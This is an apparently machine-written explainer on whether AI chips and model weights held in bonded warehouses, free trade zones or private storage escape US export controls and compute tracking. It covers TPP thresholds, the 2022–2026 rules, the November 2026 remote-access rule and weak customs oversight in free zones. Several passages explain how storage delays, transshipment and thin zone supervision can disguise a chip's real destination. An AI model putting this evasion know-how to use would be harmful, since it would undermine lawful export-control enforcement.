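# AI chips and model weights in bonded or unmonitored storage: can they escape export controls and compute accounting?

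## What are bonded storage, controlled chips and model weights?

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Data centres use the most powerful ones by the thousand. The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of such chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The limits are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on civilian goods, software and technology with military uses, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. A company may need a licence to export a controlled item from the United States, to move it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or to change its user or use within one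 country (an in-country transfer).

A buyer can leave an AI chip unused for months in a warehouse under customs supervision, a free trade zone or a private storeroom, and a trained AI model can stay on a disk for as long as the disk lasts. Such storage raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether export controls still apply to the stored item, which is a legal question, and whether anyone can tell where it is, which is a factual one. The factual question matters both to governments enforcing the law and to people attempting compute accounting, which means tracking how much AI computing power exists, where it is and who controls it.

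Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), US export rules apply to goods in a US foreign trade zone and to US-origin goods anywhere in the world. A chip can be subject to these rules even if the US government doesn't know which building it is in.

### The route of a server

The H100, a processor that the US company Nvidia announced in 2022, is a convenient example. Nvidia designs it, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the die, a single piece of silicon. The full design has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres (NVIDIA, 2022). A packager then mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the processor with data.

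Export rules already apply at this early stage. In US terms, TSMC is a "front-end fabricator" and an outside packager is an "OSAT" (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires both kinds of firm to presume that an advanced logic chip they ship is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise in one of a few prescribed ways. A November 2026 rule narrowed those options for designers in some countries.

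A packaged chip is of little use by itself. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus install several in one machine together with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling, so people usually buy, ship and store whole servers or racks. The maker may sell to a data-centre operator directly or through a distributor. The operator may then rent out the computing power to customers who never see the hardware. Some buyers only take delivery and send the machines on to somebody else. Epoch AI calls such a firm a pass-through entity, and several smuggling cases in its study involve one.

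Hardware can sit in storage at almost every handover on this route. Packaged chips are stored until a server maker orders them. Finished servers are stored by the maker or distributor, then again at a port or airport between carriers. An importer may keep them in a bonded warehouse or a free trade zone until it finds a buyer. After customs release the servers, the buyer may store them itself because the data centre doesn't yet have power or a finished hall. Crates can even sit unopened inside the data centre. The reasons for these delays are mostly ordinary, so it is hard to infer much from a long one.

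### Bonded warehouses, free trade zones and transshipment

National customs laws differ in detail, but many follow the revised Kyoto Convention of the World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body for customs administrations. The convention's *Specific Annex D* (2008) covers both warehouses and zones.

A bonded warehouse (the annex calls it a customs warehouse) stores imported goods under customs supervision, with duty and tax unpaid, until their owner releases them into the country or re-exports them. Customs must approve how the warehouse keeps its stock records. The owner may inspect and repack the goods, split a consignment, move it to another bonded warehouse, or sell it while it is in storage. Each country sets a maximum stay, which must be at least a year for non-perishable goods. In the United States the maximum is five years, according to USAFacts' *Bonded warehouse definition*,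 and the customs service and the warehouse's proprietor have joint custody of the goods.

Traders use these warehouses mainly to help cash flow. A distributor might store 200 imported servers in one before it has found customers for them. If it then sells 50 locally and ships 150 to a neighbouring country, it owes import duty and tax only on the 50, and not until they leave the warehouse. *Bonded warehouse*, a guide from Canada's business development bank (BDC), lists faster delivery from stock held near foreign customers as another reason to use them.

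A free trade zone is an area whose goods count as outside the customs territory for import duties and taxes. The country's other laws normally still apply there. Supervision is lighter than in a bonded warehouse. Under the annex, countries should limit how long goods can be stored in a zone only in exceptional circumstances. The annex also recommends that customs not require a separate declaration for goods arriving directly from abroad if the accompanying documents already contain the information. Customs still have the right to check goods in a zone at any time.

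They may not use that right often. The introduction to an older treaty text, the United Nations' *Annex Concerning Free Zones* (1979), described goods in the zones as free from "the usual Customs control", and that outlook seems to survive in part. *Free Trade Zones and Financial Crime*, a commentary by Anton Moiseienko, Alexandria Reid and Isabella Chase for the British security think tank RUSI, reports that private companies or public-private partnerships typically run the zones and in most cases see more of what goes on there than customs do. It also finds that enforcing other laws often comes second to attracting trade. The commentary covers smuggling and money laundering in general and does not discuss chips, and conditions vary a great deal from zone to zone.

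Transshipment means moving goods from one carrier to another in a country on the way to their destination. Airlines and shipping lines do it constantly because they route cargo through hubs. Under the World Customs Organization's *Specific Annex E* (2008), the customs procedure of that name covers only goods that arrive and leave within the area of a single customs office. The carrier files one declaration, which can be an ordinary commercial or transport document, and pays no duty. Goods that cross the country to another port travel under a related procedure, customs transit. Customs can seal the container for that journey, but the annex recommends leaving it unsealed if the papers identify the goods beyond doubt.

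### Three kinds of undeclared storage

Chips "outside declared channels" may be smuggled, but the phrase applies equally to two situations in which nobody has broken any law.

Customs may know about chips that an analyst would miss by adding up published imports. Servers in a bonded warehouse appear in stock records, and officials can inspect them. Some statistical offices count goods as imports when they cross the border, but others wait until the goods leave the warehouse or zone for the home market. Cargo that only changes planes is generally left out of import figures.

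Goods may also be kept lawfully, and without concealment, in private storage that nobody has to report. Customs supervision ends once the importer has paid what it owes and the goods are released. If the owner then puts the servers in a rented building, and no law requires it to tell anyone, the only records of them are the owner's books and the seller's invoices.

In concealment and false declaration, the paperwork exists but is wrong. It misdescribes the goods or names a buyer who will not be the user. The aim is usually diversion, which means sending a controlled item to an unauthorised user, use or country. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees did this by selling servers to a front company that was sending them on to China.

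An outsider often cannot tell these situations apart. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 might have been in boxes somewhere or in China, and Epoch AI's estimate allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

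### Measuring chips: TPP and the H100-equivalent

The control list needs a test that sorts chips by power whatever their brand. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. A manufacturer's advertised speed normally includes that doubling already, so in practice one takes the advertised figure and multiplies it by the bit length.

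For an H100, the advertised speed is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures from 2022, the H100 did 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,000 trillion at 16 bits, and both give a TPP of 16,000. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that the same specifications list for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

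In the February 2025 text of the control list, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class (entry 3A090.a) if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of die) is at least 5.92. The H100 meets both tests. Its TPP of 15,832 is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, and dividing that TPP by its die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 19. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which fits the lower figure of 1,600.

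TPP can also be added up across machines, and the newest US rule relies on this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the term.) The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 758 H100s, close to the 750 reported in the press.

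Researchers who count computing power mostly use a different unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), or the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. Epoch AI bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second. An older Nvidia chip, the A100, counts as a little under a third of an H100, so 400 A100s equal 126 H100e. Newer chips count as more than one H100 each. The 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites, most of them B200s, equal about 111,000 H100e. Estimating computing power from a chip count therefore requires knowing the models.

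H100e measures a chip's speed but not its memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but it has more and better memory and is better at running models that have already been trained. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents a newer index from Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the total 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold by the new index, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index is rough. In a check with one large model, a recent Nvidia chip produced about half the output that the index predicted. H100e remains the common unit for measuring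 stockpiles, and it is better suited to counting hardware than to forecasting what the hardware could do.

### Model weights

Today's AI models are essentially very long lists of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output is good, which for the strongest models takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. After training, the weights and a modest amount of code are enough to run the model on suitable hardware. The weights are stored in one or more files, small enough to fit on disks that a person can carry.

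Model weights are files, so someone can copy them without leaving a visible gap, as a stolen server would, and the copies can be in many places at once. Customs procedures are designed for goods that arrive on some means of transport and pass an office where an official can inspect them. Weights sent across a border over a network pass no such office. If someone carries them across on a disk, customs officials may see the disk but have no reason to ask what is on it. Nobody needs a bonded warehouse for weights, because there is no duty to defer.

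Export law is less tied to physical things. The EAR cover software and technology as well as commodities, so a government can in principle control a file that no customs officer handles. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing the entry, and never enforced it. The rule of November 2026 extended the controls on chips but removed 4E091, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

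## Does storage in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone take chips outside US export controls?

A chip covered by US export rules stays covered in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone, in any country and for as long as it is stored there. Its owner may not need a licence to keep it there, though. An item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS warns readers not to confuse this with a licence requirement, which exists only where another part of the regulations imposes one.

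Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can require a US licence, but storage itself does not. The owner of stored chips therefore has to consider licences when the chips arrive, when they leave, and when someone else acquires them or puts them to a new use. Until November 2026, an owner in Singapore or Malaysia could take most of these steps without a licence if no Chinese company was involved, but that is no longer the case.

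### How US rules cover a chip made in Taiwan

Section 734.3 of the EAR lists the items under BIS jurisdiction. Besides US-origin goods anywhere in the world, the list covers everything in the United States, including goods in a US foreign trade zone and goods passing through from one foreign country to another. Servers flown from Taiwan to Brazil by way of Miami are subject to the EAR while they are in Miami. The section doesn't mention US bonded warehouses by name, but it covers the goods in them because they are in the United States.

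The same section mainly excludes published information and goods that other US agencies control exclusively, such as weapons. It does not exclude goods in storage or goods on which duty is still unpaid.

The State Department's rules on arms exports are more explicit. Under 22 CFR 123.6, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Foreign trade zones and U.S. Customs and Border Protection bonded warehouses*, US zones and bonded warehouses are integral parts of the United States. Moving a weapon from a factory to a US bonded warehouse needs no export licence, but sending it from there to a foreign country always does, "regardless of how the articles reached the zone or warehouse". Even a foreign-made weapon that has only stopped in a US zone needs a licence to leave. These rules don't apply to commercial AI chips. Under the EAR, sending a chip abroad from a US zone is also an export, but whether it needs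 a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the use.

Origin alone would leave a gap, because TSMC fabricates the H100 in Taiwan. BIS fills it with the foreign direct product rule, under which certain foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR because of the US technology used to make them. The version for advanced computing is section 734.9(h). A chip can meet its production test in either of two ways:

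- The chip is the direct product of listed US technology or software.
- The chip comes from a factory outside the United States that is itself a direct product of listed US technology or software, or that has a "major component" which is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

The chip must also belong to one of the advanced-computing entries on the control list, such as 3A090. A leading-edge chip factory contains hundreds of machines, many from US suppliers, and a single essential US machine is enough to meet the rule's condition on manufacturing equipment. Current Nvidia chips therefore seem very likely to fall under the rule.

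The rule also has a destination test, but it no longer excludes much, because it is met if the exporter knows that the chip is going to any location worldwide. BIS introduced this wording with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and kept it when it repealed most of that rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The wording helps BIS control stored goods, because a distributor may not know for months who will finally buy its servers, and the chips in them are subject to the EAR in the meantime.

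A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to them when it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to the National Law Review (2026). This holds even though some foreign-made goods fall outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up no more than 25% of their value.

### Goods that only pass through a country

For licensing, an export that passes through other countries counts as an export to its destination. If a seller ships servers to Hong Kong with a two-week stop in a Singapore warehouse, it is exporting them to Hong Kong. The length of the stop and the customs procedure don't change this. The same rule applies to reexports.

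The rules are less simple for unsold stock, such as servers that a distributor sends to a Malaysian free trade zone before it has a buyer. Their destination is then Malaysia, and shipping them later to Hong Kong is a separate reexport with its own licence requirement. The first shipment is lawful if the exporter did not know about the second. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, so an exporter can't protect itself just by not asking. Still, it is difficult to prove what a seller knew about a sale made six months later, and the delay between the two shipments makes a warehouse attractive to someone who wants to disguise a destination.

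Selling a server in Malaysia to a new user is an in-country transfer even if the server stays in the same warehouse, but moving it to another Malaysian warehouse for the same owner and purpose is not. US export controls treat a foreign free trade zone as part of the country it is in.

Under section 734.12, a company that has complied with a foreign country's laws must still comply with the EAR, and vice versa. A customs officer in the zone can therefore act legally under local law in releasing a server to a buyer whom US law bars from having it.

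### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Whether a stored chip may leave depends heavily on the date, because BIS has repeatedly changed the licence requirements, though the basic scope of the EAR has changed little.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first chip controls on 7 October 2022, which required licences throughout China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended them. The amendment dropped the measure of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and added a test of performance density, so that companies could not get round the limits by buying a larger number of smaller chips.

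The 2023 rule, which took effect that November, also covered more places. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists about 45 countries and territories for which exporters then needed a licence, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kazakhstan and Vietnam. BIS would presume approval for about half of them, including these four, and denial for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations).

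The 2023 rule also introduced a headquarters test, which matters more for storage. Exporters now needed a licence to supply any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Because the test depends on the company's headquarters rather than the place of delivery, a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary could not avoid it by taking delivery in a free trade zone there.

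In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to the whole world through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. The main exceptions included one for 18 allies and one for small orders, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Until then, exporters to Singapore or Malaysia formally needed a licence but could ignore the requirement.

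License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which came from the Diffusion Rule and is still in force, mentions storage directly. It lets companies send chips without an individual licence to private firms outside Macau and the D:5 countries, if the recipient has no headquarters or ultimate parent there. The ultimate end use must be the development, production or storage of the chips. This seems to suit a server maker that keeps chips between stages of assembly. It is less clear that a trader could use it, because a trader stores servers to sell them to somebody else, who will run them.

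In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China. In practice, these are chips of roughly the H200's class. Exporters still need a licence. According to the Federal Register (2026), a supplier's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

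After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shelved the Diffusion Rule, it clarified that certain older chip controls remained in effect. In May 2026 it issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries, which the 2023 headquarters test already covered. The interim final rule on remote access took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Because the rule is interim final, companies must comply while BIS considers the comments. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

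### Licences for Singapore, Malaysia and other storage hubs

The November rule affects warehouses most directly by requiring a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the intended use. BIS regards these five countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. It will decide applications case by case, considering how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS.

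Exporters need no such licence if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must report these transactions to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia much as before, while a Malaysian company needs a licence for the same servers.

Two law firms describe the UAE's position differently. Morrison Foerster says the November rule restores the older requirements for the country groups on the 2023 list, which already included the UAE. Holland & Knight presents the UAE requirement as new and reports an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. On either account, sending controlled chips to a free zone in the UAE requires a licence unless everyone involved is preapproved.

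Traders could instead store chips in a country that has no such requirement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also said that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the US control system. But adding a country takes time, and chips can reach a new zone before BIS acts. The headquarters test and the data-centre control would still apply to those chips because both are worldwide.

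### The worldwide data-centre control

Section 744.24, the other main addition, addresses a practice that the earlier controls allowed, or appeared to allow. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are destined for any data centre outside the US that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, and access through an intermediary, including a customer that trains models on a Chinese company's behalf. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

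Another article in the National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips. Exceeding it takes 758 H100s, which fill 95 servers of eight chips each. With newer Nvidia chips, it takes 334 B200s, which fit in five racks of 72, or 223 B300s. The small-order exception in the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much computing power, at 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year.

The threshold measures the computing power that the restricted customers can use, which may be much less than the data centre has. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies is providing about 7.9 million TPP and stays below it. But operators can't stay below it by dividing customers among buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital link is sufficient. Two linked sites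 that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies provide

2 × 400 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP,

which is over the limit. Once a data centre is over it, an exporter needs a licence to send even one more server there.

The seller must find out who its customer's customers are. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This could complicate sales of warehoused stock, because a distributor has no data centre to ask until it finds a buyer.

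Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company may still rent computing power in Virginia without triggering this control. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using third countries to get round the limits on shipments, and it is narrower than a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies.

### Chips already abroad, and shipments under way

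Chips bought before the rule and kept in storage since then mostly do not remain under the old terms. The new requirements apply to what happens to the chips after 19 November 2026, whatever the date of the original sale.

Under section 744.24, a later switch from permitted to prohibited use counts as an in-country transfer, and the party making the switch needs a licence. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a chip lawfully installed abroad can come under the control without moving, because a different customer logs in.

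Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence must now notify the recipient of the 12-million threshold and of the user's own duty to obtain the licence. Buyers who took delivery before November received no such notice, so some owners of older stock may well not know that the rule affects them.

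Some hardware needs a licence key from the vendor before its features work, and the EAR control the key in the same way as the hardware. If BIS imposes a licence requirement after the original sale, it applies to later shipments of both the hardware and the key. A vendor could therefore need a US licence to send a key for servers that left its warehouse years ago. This does little to control hardware that runs without a key.

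Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments already under way on the publication date may also be completed under the earlier rules if they finish within 30 days, by 19 December 2026. This helps a distributor whose servers were already at sea, but it probably does little for one whose servers were in a warehouse awaiting a buyer, because no shipment was under way.

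### Did "for an entity" always include remote use?

The most disputed part of the November rule concerns past shipments. Since the 2023 rule, section 744.23 has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Many companies thought this covered only the recipient of the hardware. BIS now says the requirement has always been broader. On its reading, a shipment to Malaysia is also "for" a Chinese company if that company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises companies that have broken the requirement under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily.

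The lawyers' first objection is that this is retroactive. The National Law Review article that converts the threshold into hardware notes that the 2023 text did not expressly include renting out computing power, and that companies built data centres in Southeast Asia on the assumption that it was lawful. BIS had encouraged that assumption. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. It concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about earlier data centres "significant but contestable".

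The two positions are partly compatible. The 2009 opinion was about the service, whereas section 744.23 is about the shipment of hardware. Renting out a chip might not be an export, but sending 1,000 chips to Malaysia to fill a Chinese company's order for computing power might still be a shipment "for" that company. This argument is reasonable where an operator built a data centre for one Chinese tenant. It is much weaker where the tenant arrived a year after the chips did, because the exporter could hardly have known whom the shipment was for.

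The second objection concerns BIS's authority. Congress gave BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale question whether that includes a service that a foreign company provides with chips it already owns. They also point out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access but has not become law. It is not obvious why BIS wanted the bill if it already had that power.

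BIS's best answer is that section 744.24 formally regulates the hardware. A change of end use already counted as an in-country transfer, and the agency is applying that principle to a new kind of use. This answer is weakest for the 90-day deadline, because an operator that served Chinese customers before November and continues to do so has not changed the hardware's end use. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. This may be why the stated penalty is future restrictions on exports to the operator.

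The owner of stored chips gains little from either dispute. A court can find that a sale to Hong Kong requires a licence without accepting BIS's reading of "for an entity". If the chips have never run, switching them on for a Chinese customer in 2027 is a new use, so the owner can't argue that it is continuing an old one. The owner could still challenge BIS's authority over remote access.

### An example: 100 servers in a Malaysian zone

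In June 2026 a server maker ships 100 servers, each containing eight H100s, from Taiwan to a distributor headquartered in Singapore. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12,665,600. In August the distributor moves the servers to a free trade zone in Malaysia. The distributor has no Chinese owners, and the server maker has no reason to expect a Chinese customer. The servers are subject to the EAR throughout. The table shows when somebody needs a licence.

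| Event | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The maker ships the servers to Singapore, or the distributor sends them on to Malaysia | Only under the unenforced Diffusion Rule | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| The servers stay in the zone with the same owner and purpose | No | No |
| The distributor sells them to a Malaysian data-centre company | Only under the unenforced Diffusion Rule | Yes |
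| The distributor sells them to the Malaysian subsidiary of a US company | Only under the unenforced Diffusion Rule | No, if the distributor reports the sale |
| The distributor ships them to a buyer in Hong Kong | Yes | Yes |
| A company headquartered in Hong Kong buys them and leaves them in the zone | Yes | Yes |
| A data centre in Malaysia runs all 800 chips for a Chinese company | Disputed | Yes |

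The two shipments in June and August were lawful in practice, and the new rule doesn't make them unlawful retroactively. The distributor also doesn't need a licence on 19 November simply because it has the servers. But it needs one for almost anything it might do with them next, even shipping them back to its own premises in Singapore, because that is now a reexport to one of the five countries.

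The sale to Hong Kong already needed a licence before the November rule. Hong Kong counts as part of China for US export control (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026), and routing the crates through Bangkok would not change the destination. If the buyer leaves the servers in Malaysia, the headquarters test applies instead, because the new end user is headquartered in a D:5 jurisdiction. The distributor could apply under the January 2026 policy, but a reseller in Malaysia would have difficulty meeting that policy's conditions on the supplier's sales in the United States.

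Now suppose the distributor keeps the servers, installs them in its own Malaysian data centre and rents them out. Installing them would probably count as a change of end use and need a licence if the distributor had declared them as stock for resale, but may not if it always intended to run them there. Section 744.24 would apply if a Chinese company rented all 800 chips, because their combined 12,665,600 TPP is just over the limit, but not if a German company did.

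Renting fewer chips to the Chinese company doesn't necessarily remove the need for a licence. With 700 chips, the company gets about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the threshold in section 744.24, but also 87.5% of the data centre's computing power. That makes it the primary remote user on BIS's reading of section 744.23, so the distributor would probably still need a licence. With 300 chips, the company gets 4.7 million TPP and 37.5% of the computing power, and neither test is met so long as it has no further capacity at a linked site and did not pay for the servers.

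## What do the countries that store or forward the chips see and require?

US licence requirements apply to chips in warehouses in Singapore or Dubai, but the customs officers who can open the crates enforce local law. US officials need the host country's consent to inspect the chips, so BIS depends heavily on what the local authorities know and will share. Those authorities often lack information because their laws may not require anyone to tell them who will use a stored server, and because many of the chips that companies there buy never enter the country.

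### What a free zone suspends

A free trade zone suspends duties and taxes, and usually some declarations. Criminal law still applies there, and so, normally, does strategic trade law, which requires exporters to get a permit for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. Singapore Customs explains in *Trade Security In Singapore* that everything done in the country's zones must comply with all Singapore laws and that zone operators get no exemptions.

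The phrase "outside the customs territory" causes much of the confusion about free zones. It refers only to the goods, and the zone itself is inside the territory, as World Customs Organization (WCO) official Yuta Takanabe explains in *Customs Procedures and Control in Free Zones* (2025).

Some countries nevertheless treat the whole zone as outside their customs territory, according to the World Customs Organization's *Practical Guidance on Free Zones* (2020). In some places, customs officers may enter a zone only if they have concrete evidence of a crime. That evidence may be hard to get, because companies sometimes file their declarations with the zone's management instead of customs.

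Even where customs have full powers, ordinary procedures collect little information about who will use the goods. The free-zone annex of the World Customs Organization's revised Kyoto Convention requires that owners be allowed to sell goods while they are in the zone. It also recommends that, for goods leaving the zone directly for another country, customs ask for no more information than the accompanying documents already contain. A pallet of servers could therefore arrive, change owners and leave on ordinary commercial papers. Inspecting the servers would not show whether the buyer named in those papers was false.

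### International rules on zones

The Kyoto annex is optional. By April 2025 only 34 of the convention's 137 parties had accepted it, according to CITES's *Free Trade Zones, Trans-shipment and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2025), an information note from the treaty body for trade in endangered species. Singapore has accepted the annex, but the UAE and the European Union have not. China, the United States and four other countries accepted it with reservations, but countries can make reservations only about the annex's recommended practices. Reservations therefore don't affect the right of customs to check goods at any time, which is a binding standard.

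The WCO's guidance goes further, recommending that customs receive declarations when goods enter and leave, have access to the zone operator's stock data, and audit the companies inside, since goods can often stay indefinitely. It also mentions frequent reports of missing cargo. But national law overrides the guidance where the two conflict. A WCO committee endorsed an updated version in May 2026 and sent it for final approval, as Freight News reported in *WCO Permanent Technical Committee advances innovation and collaboration to support Customs modernisation* (2026). The new chapters cover trusted-trader schemes and rules of origin.

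The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for free trade zones in 2019. When the OECD (2025) first surveyed how governments were applying it, 20 of the 39 adherents replied, and 12 of those had zones or a legal framework for them. All 12 reported that their authorities could demand documents and check goods at any time. Only six required companies in a zone to be physically present there and to identify their clients.

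The code would do little about stored chips even if every adherent followed it. Its definition of a free trade zone excludes customs warehouses, and its only adherents are the OECD's members and the EU. Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE and China are not among them.

In *World Customs Organization's Free Zone Guidance Calls for Increased Involvement*, written for the US non-profit CRDF Global, Matt Milton concludes that essentially none of the guidance on free zones is legally binding. Milton gives one small exception, a 2018 protocol on the illicit tobacco trade that expressly includes free zones. The endangered-species treaty also applies in free zones, because its members have agreed that it covers their whole territory. Governments have made no such agreement about AI chips.

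Nobody has a reliable count of the zones. When Clay Fuller complained about this in RUSI's *Transparency in the Backbone of Global Supply Chains*, the usual estimate was 3,500 to 4,000. Takanabe gives more than 7,000, in 145 economies. The zones are hard to count partly because countries call them by different names, such as freeports, special economic zones and export processing zones. An inspector looking for stored chips would therefore have no complete list of places to look.

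### Dubai and the Khan network

Smugglers used similar routes for nuclear equipment more than 20 years ago. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. US President George W. Bush described the network's supply route to Libya in a speech at the National Defense University in February 2004.

Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir used the computer company he ran in Dubai as a front. He had a factory in Malaysia make centrifuge parts to Pakistani designs and ship them to Dubai, where they were loaded onto a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship in October 2003 and found the parts in containers that the manifest listed as "used machine parts".

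Each leg of this journey could pass for ordinary trade, with an engineering company in Malaysia supplying a customer in Dubai and a trader in Dubai forwarding machine parts. American and British intelligence identified the shipment, not a customs check. Bush spoke of Dubai without naming a free zone, so the case is better evidence about trading hubs than about free zones. Neither Malaysia nor the UAE had a comprehensive export-control law at the time. The UAE passed one in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010.

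The UAE has 45 free zones. According to CITES, the Gulf states' shared customs law exempts goods in them from tariffs and from the usual customs controls and procedures. Customs officers may still inspect for prohibited goods, and may review documents if they suspect something illegal. That seems narrower than the right to check anything at any time, and an officer has little reason to suspect a sealed server with plausible papers.

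### Singapore

Minister Tan See Leng told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows controls agreed by groups of countries. A shipment that breaks only the US rules is therefore not an offence in Singapore, but making false claims about it can be. Police have charged four people and four companies over alleged false claims to server suppliers that Singapore firms would be the end users, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

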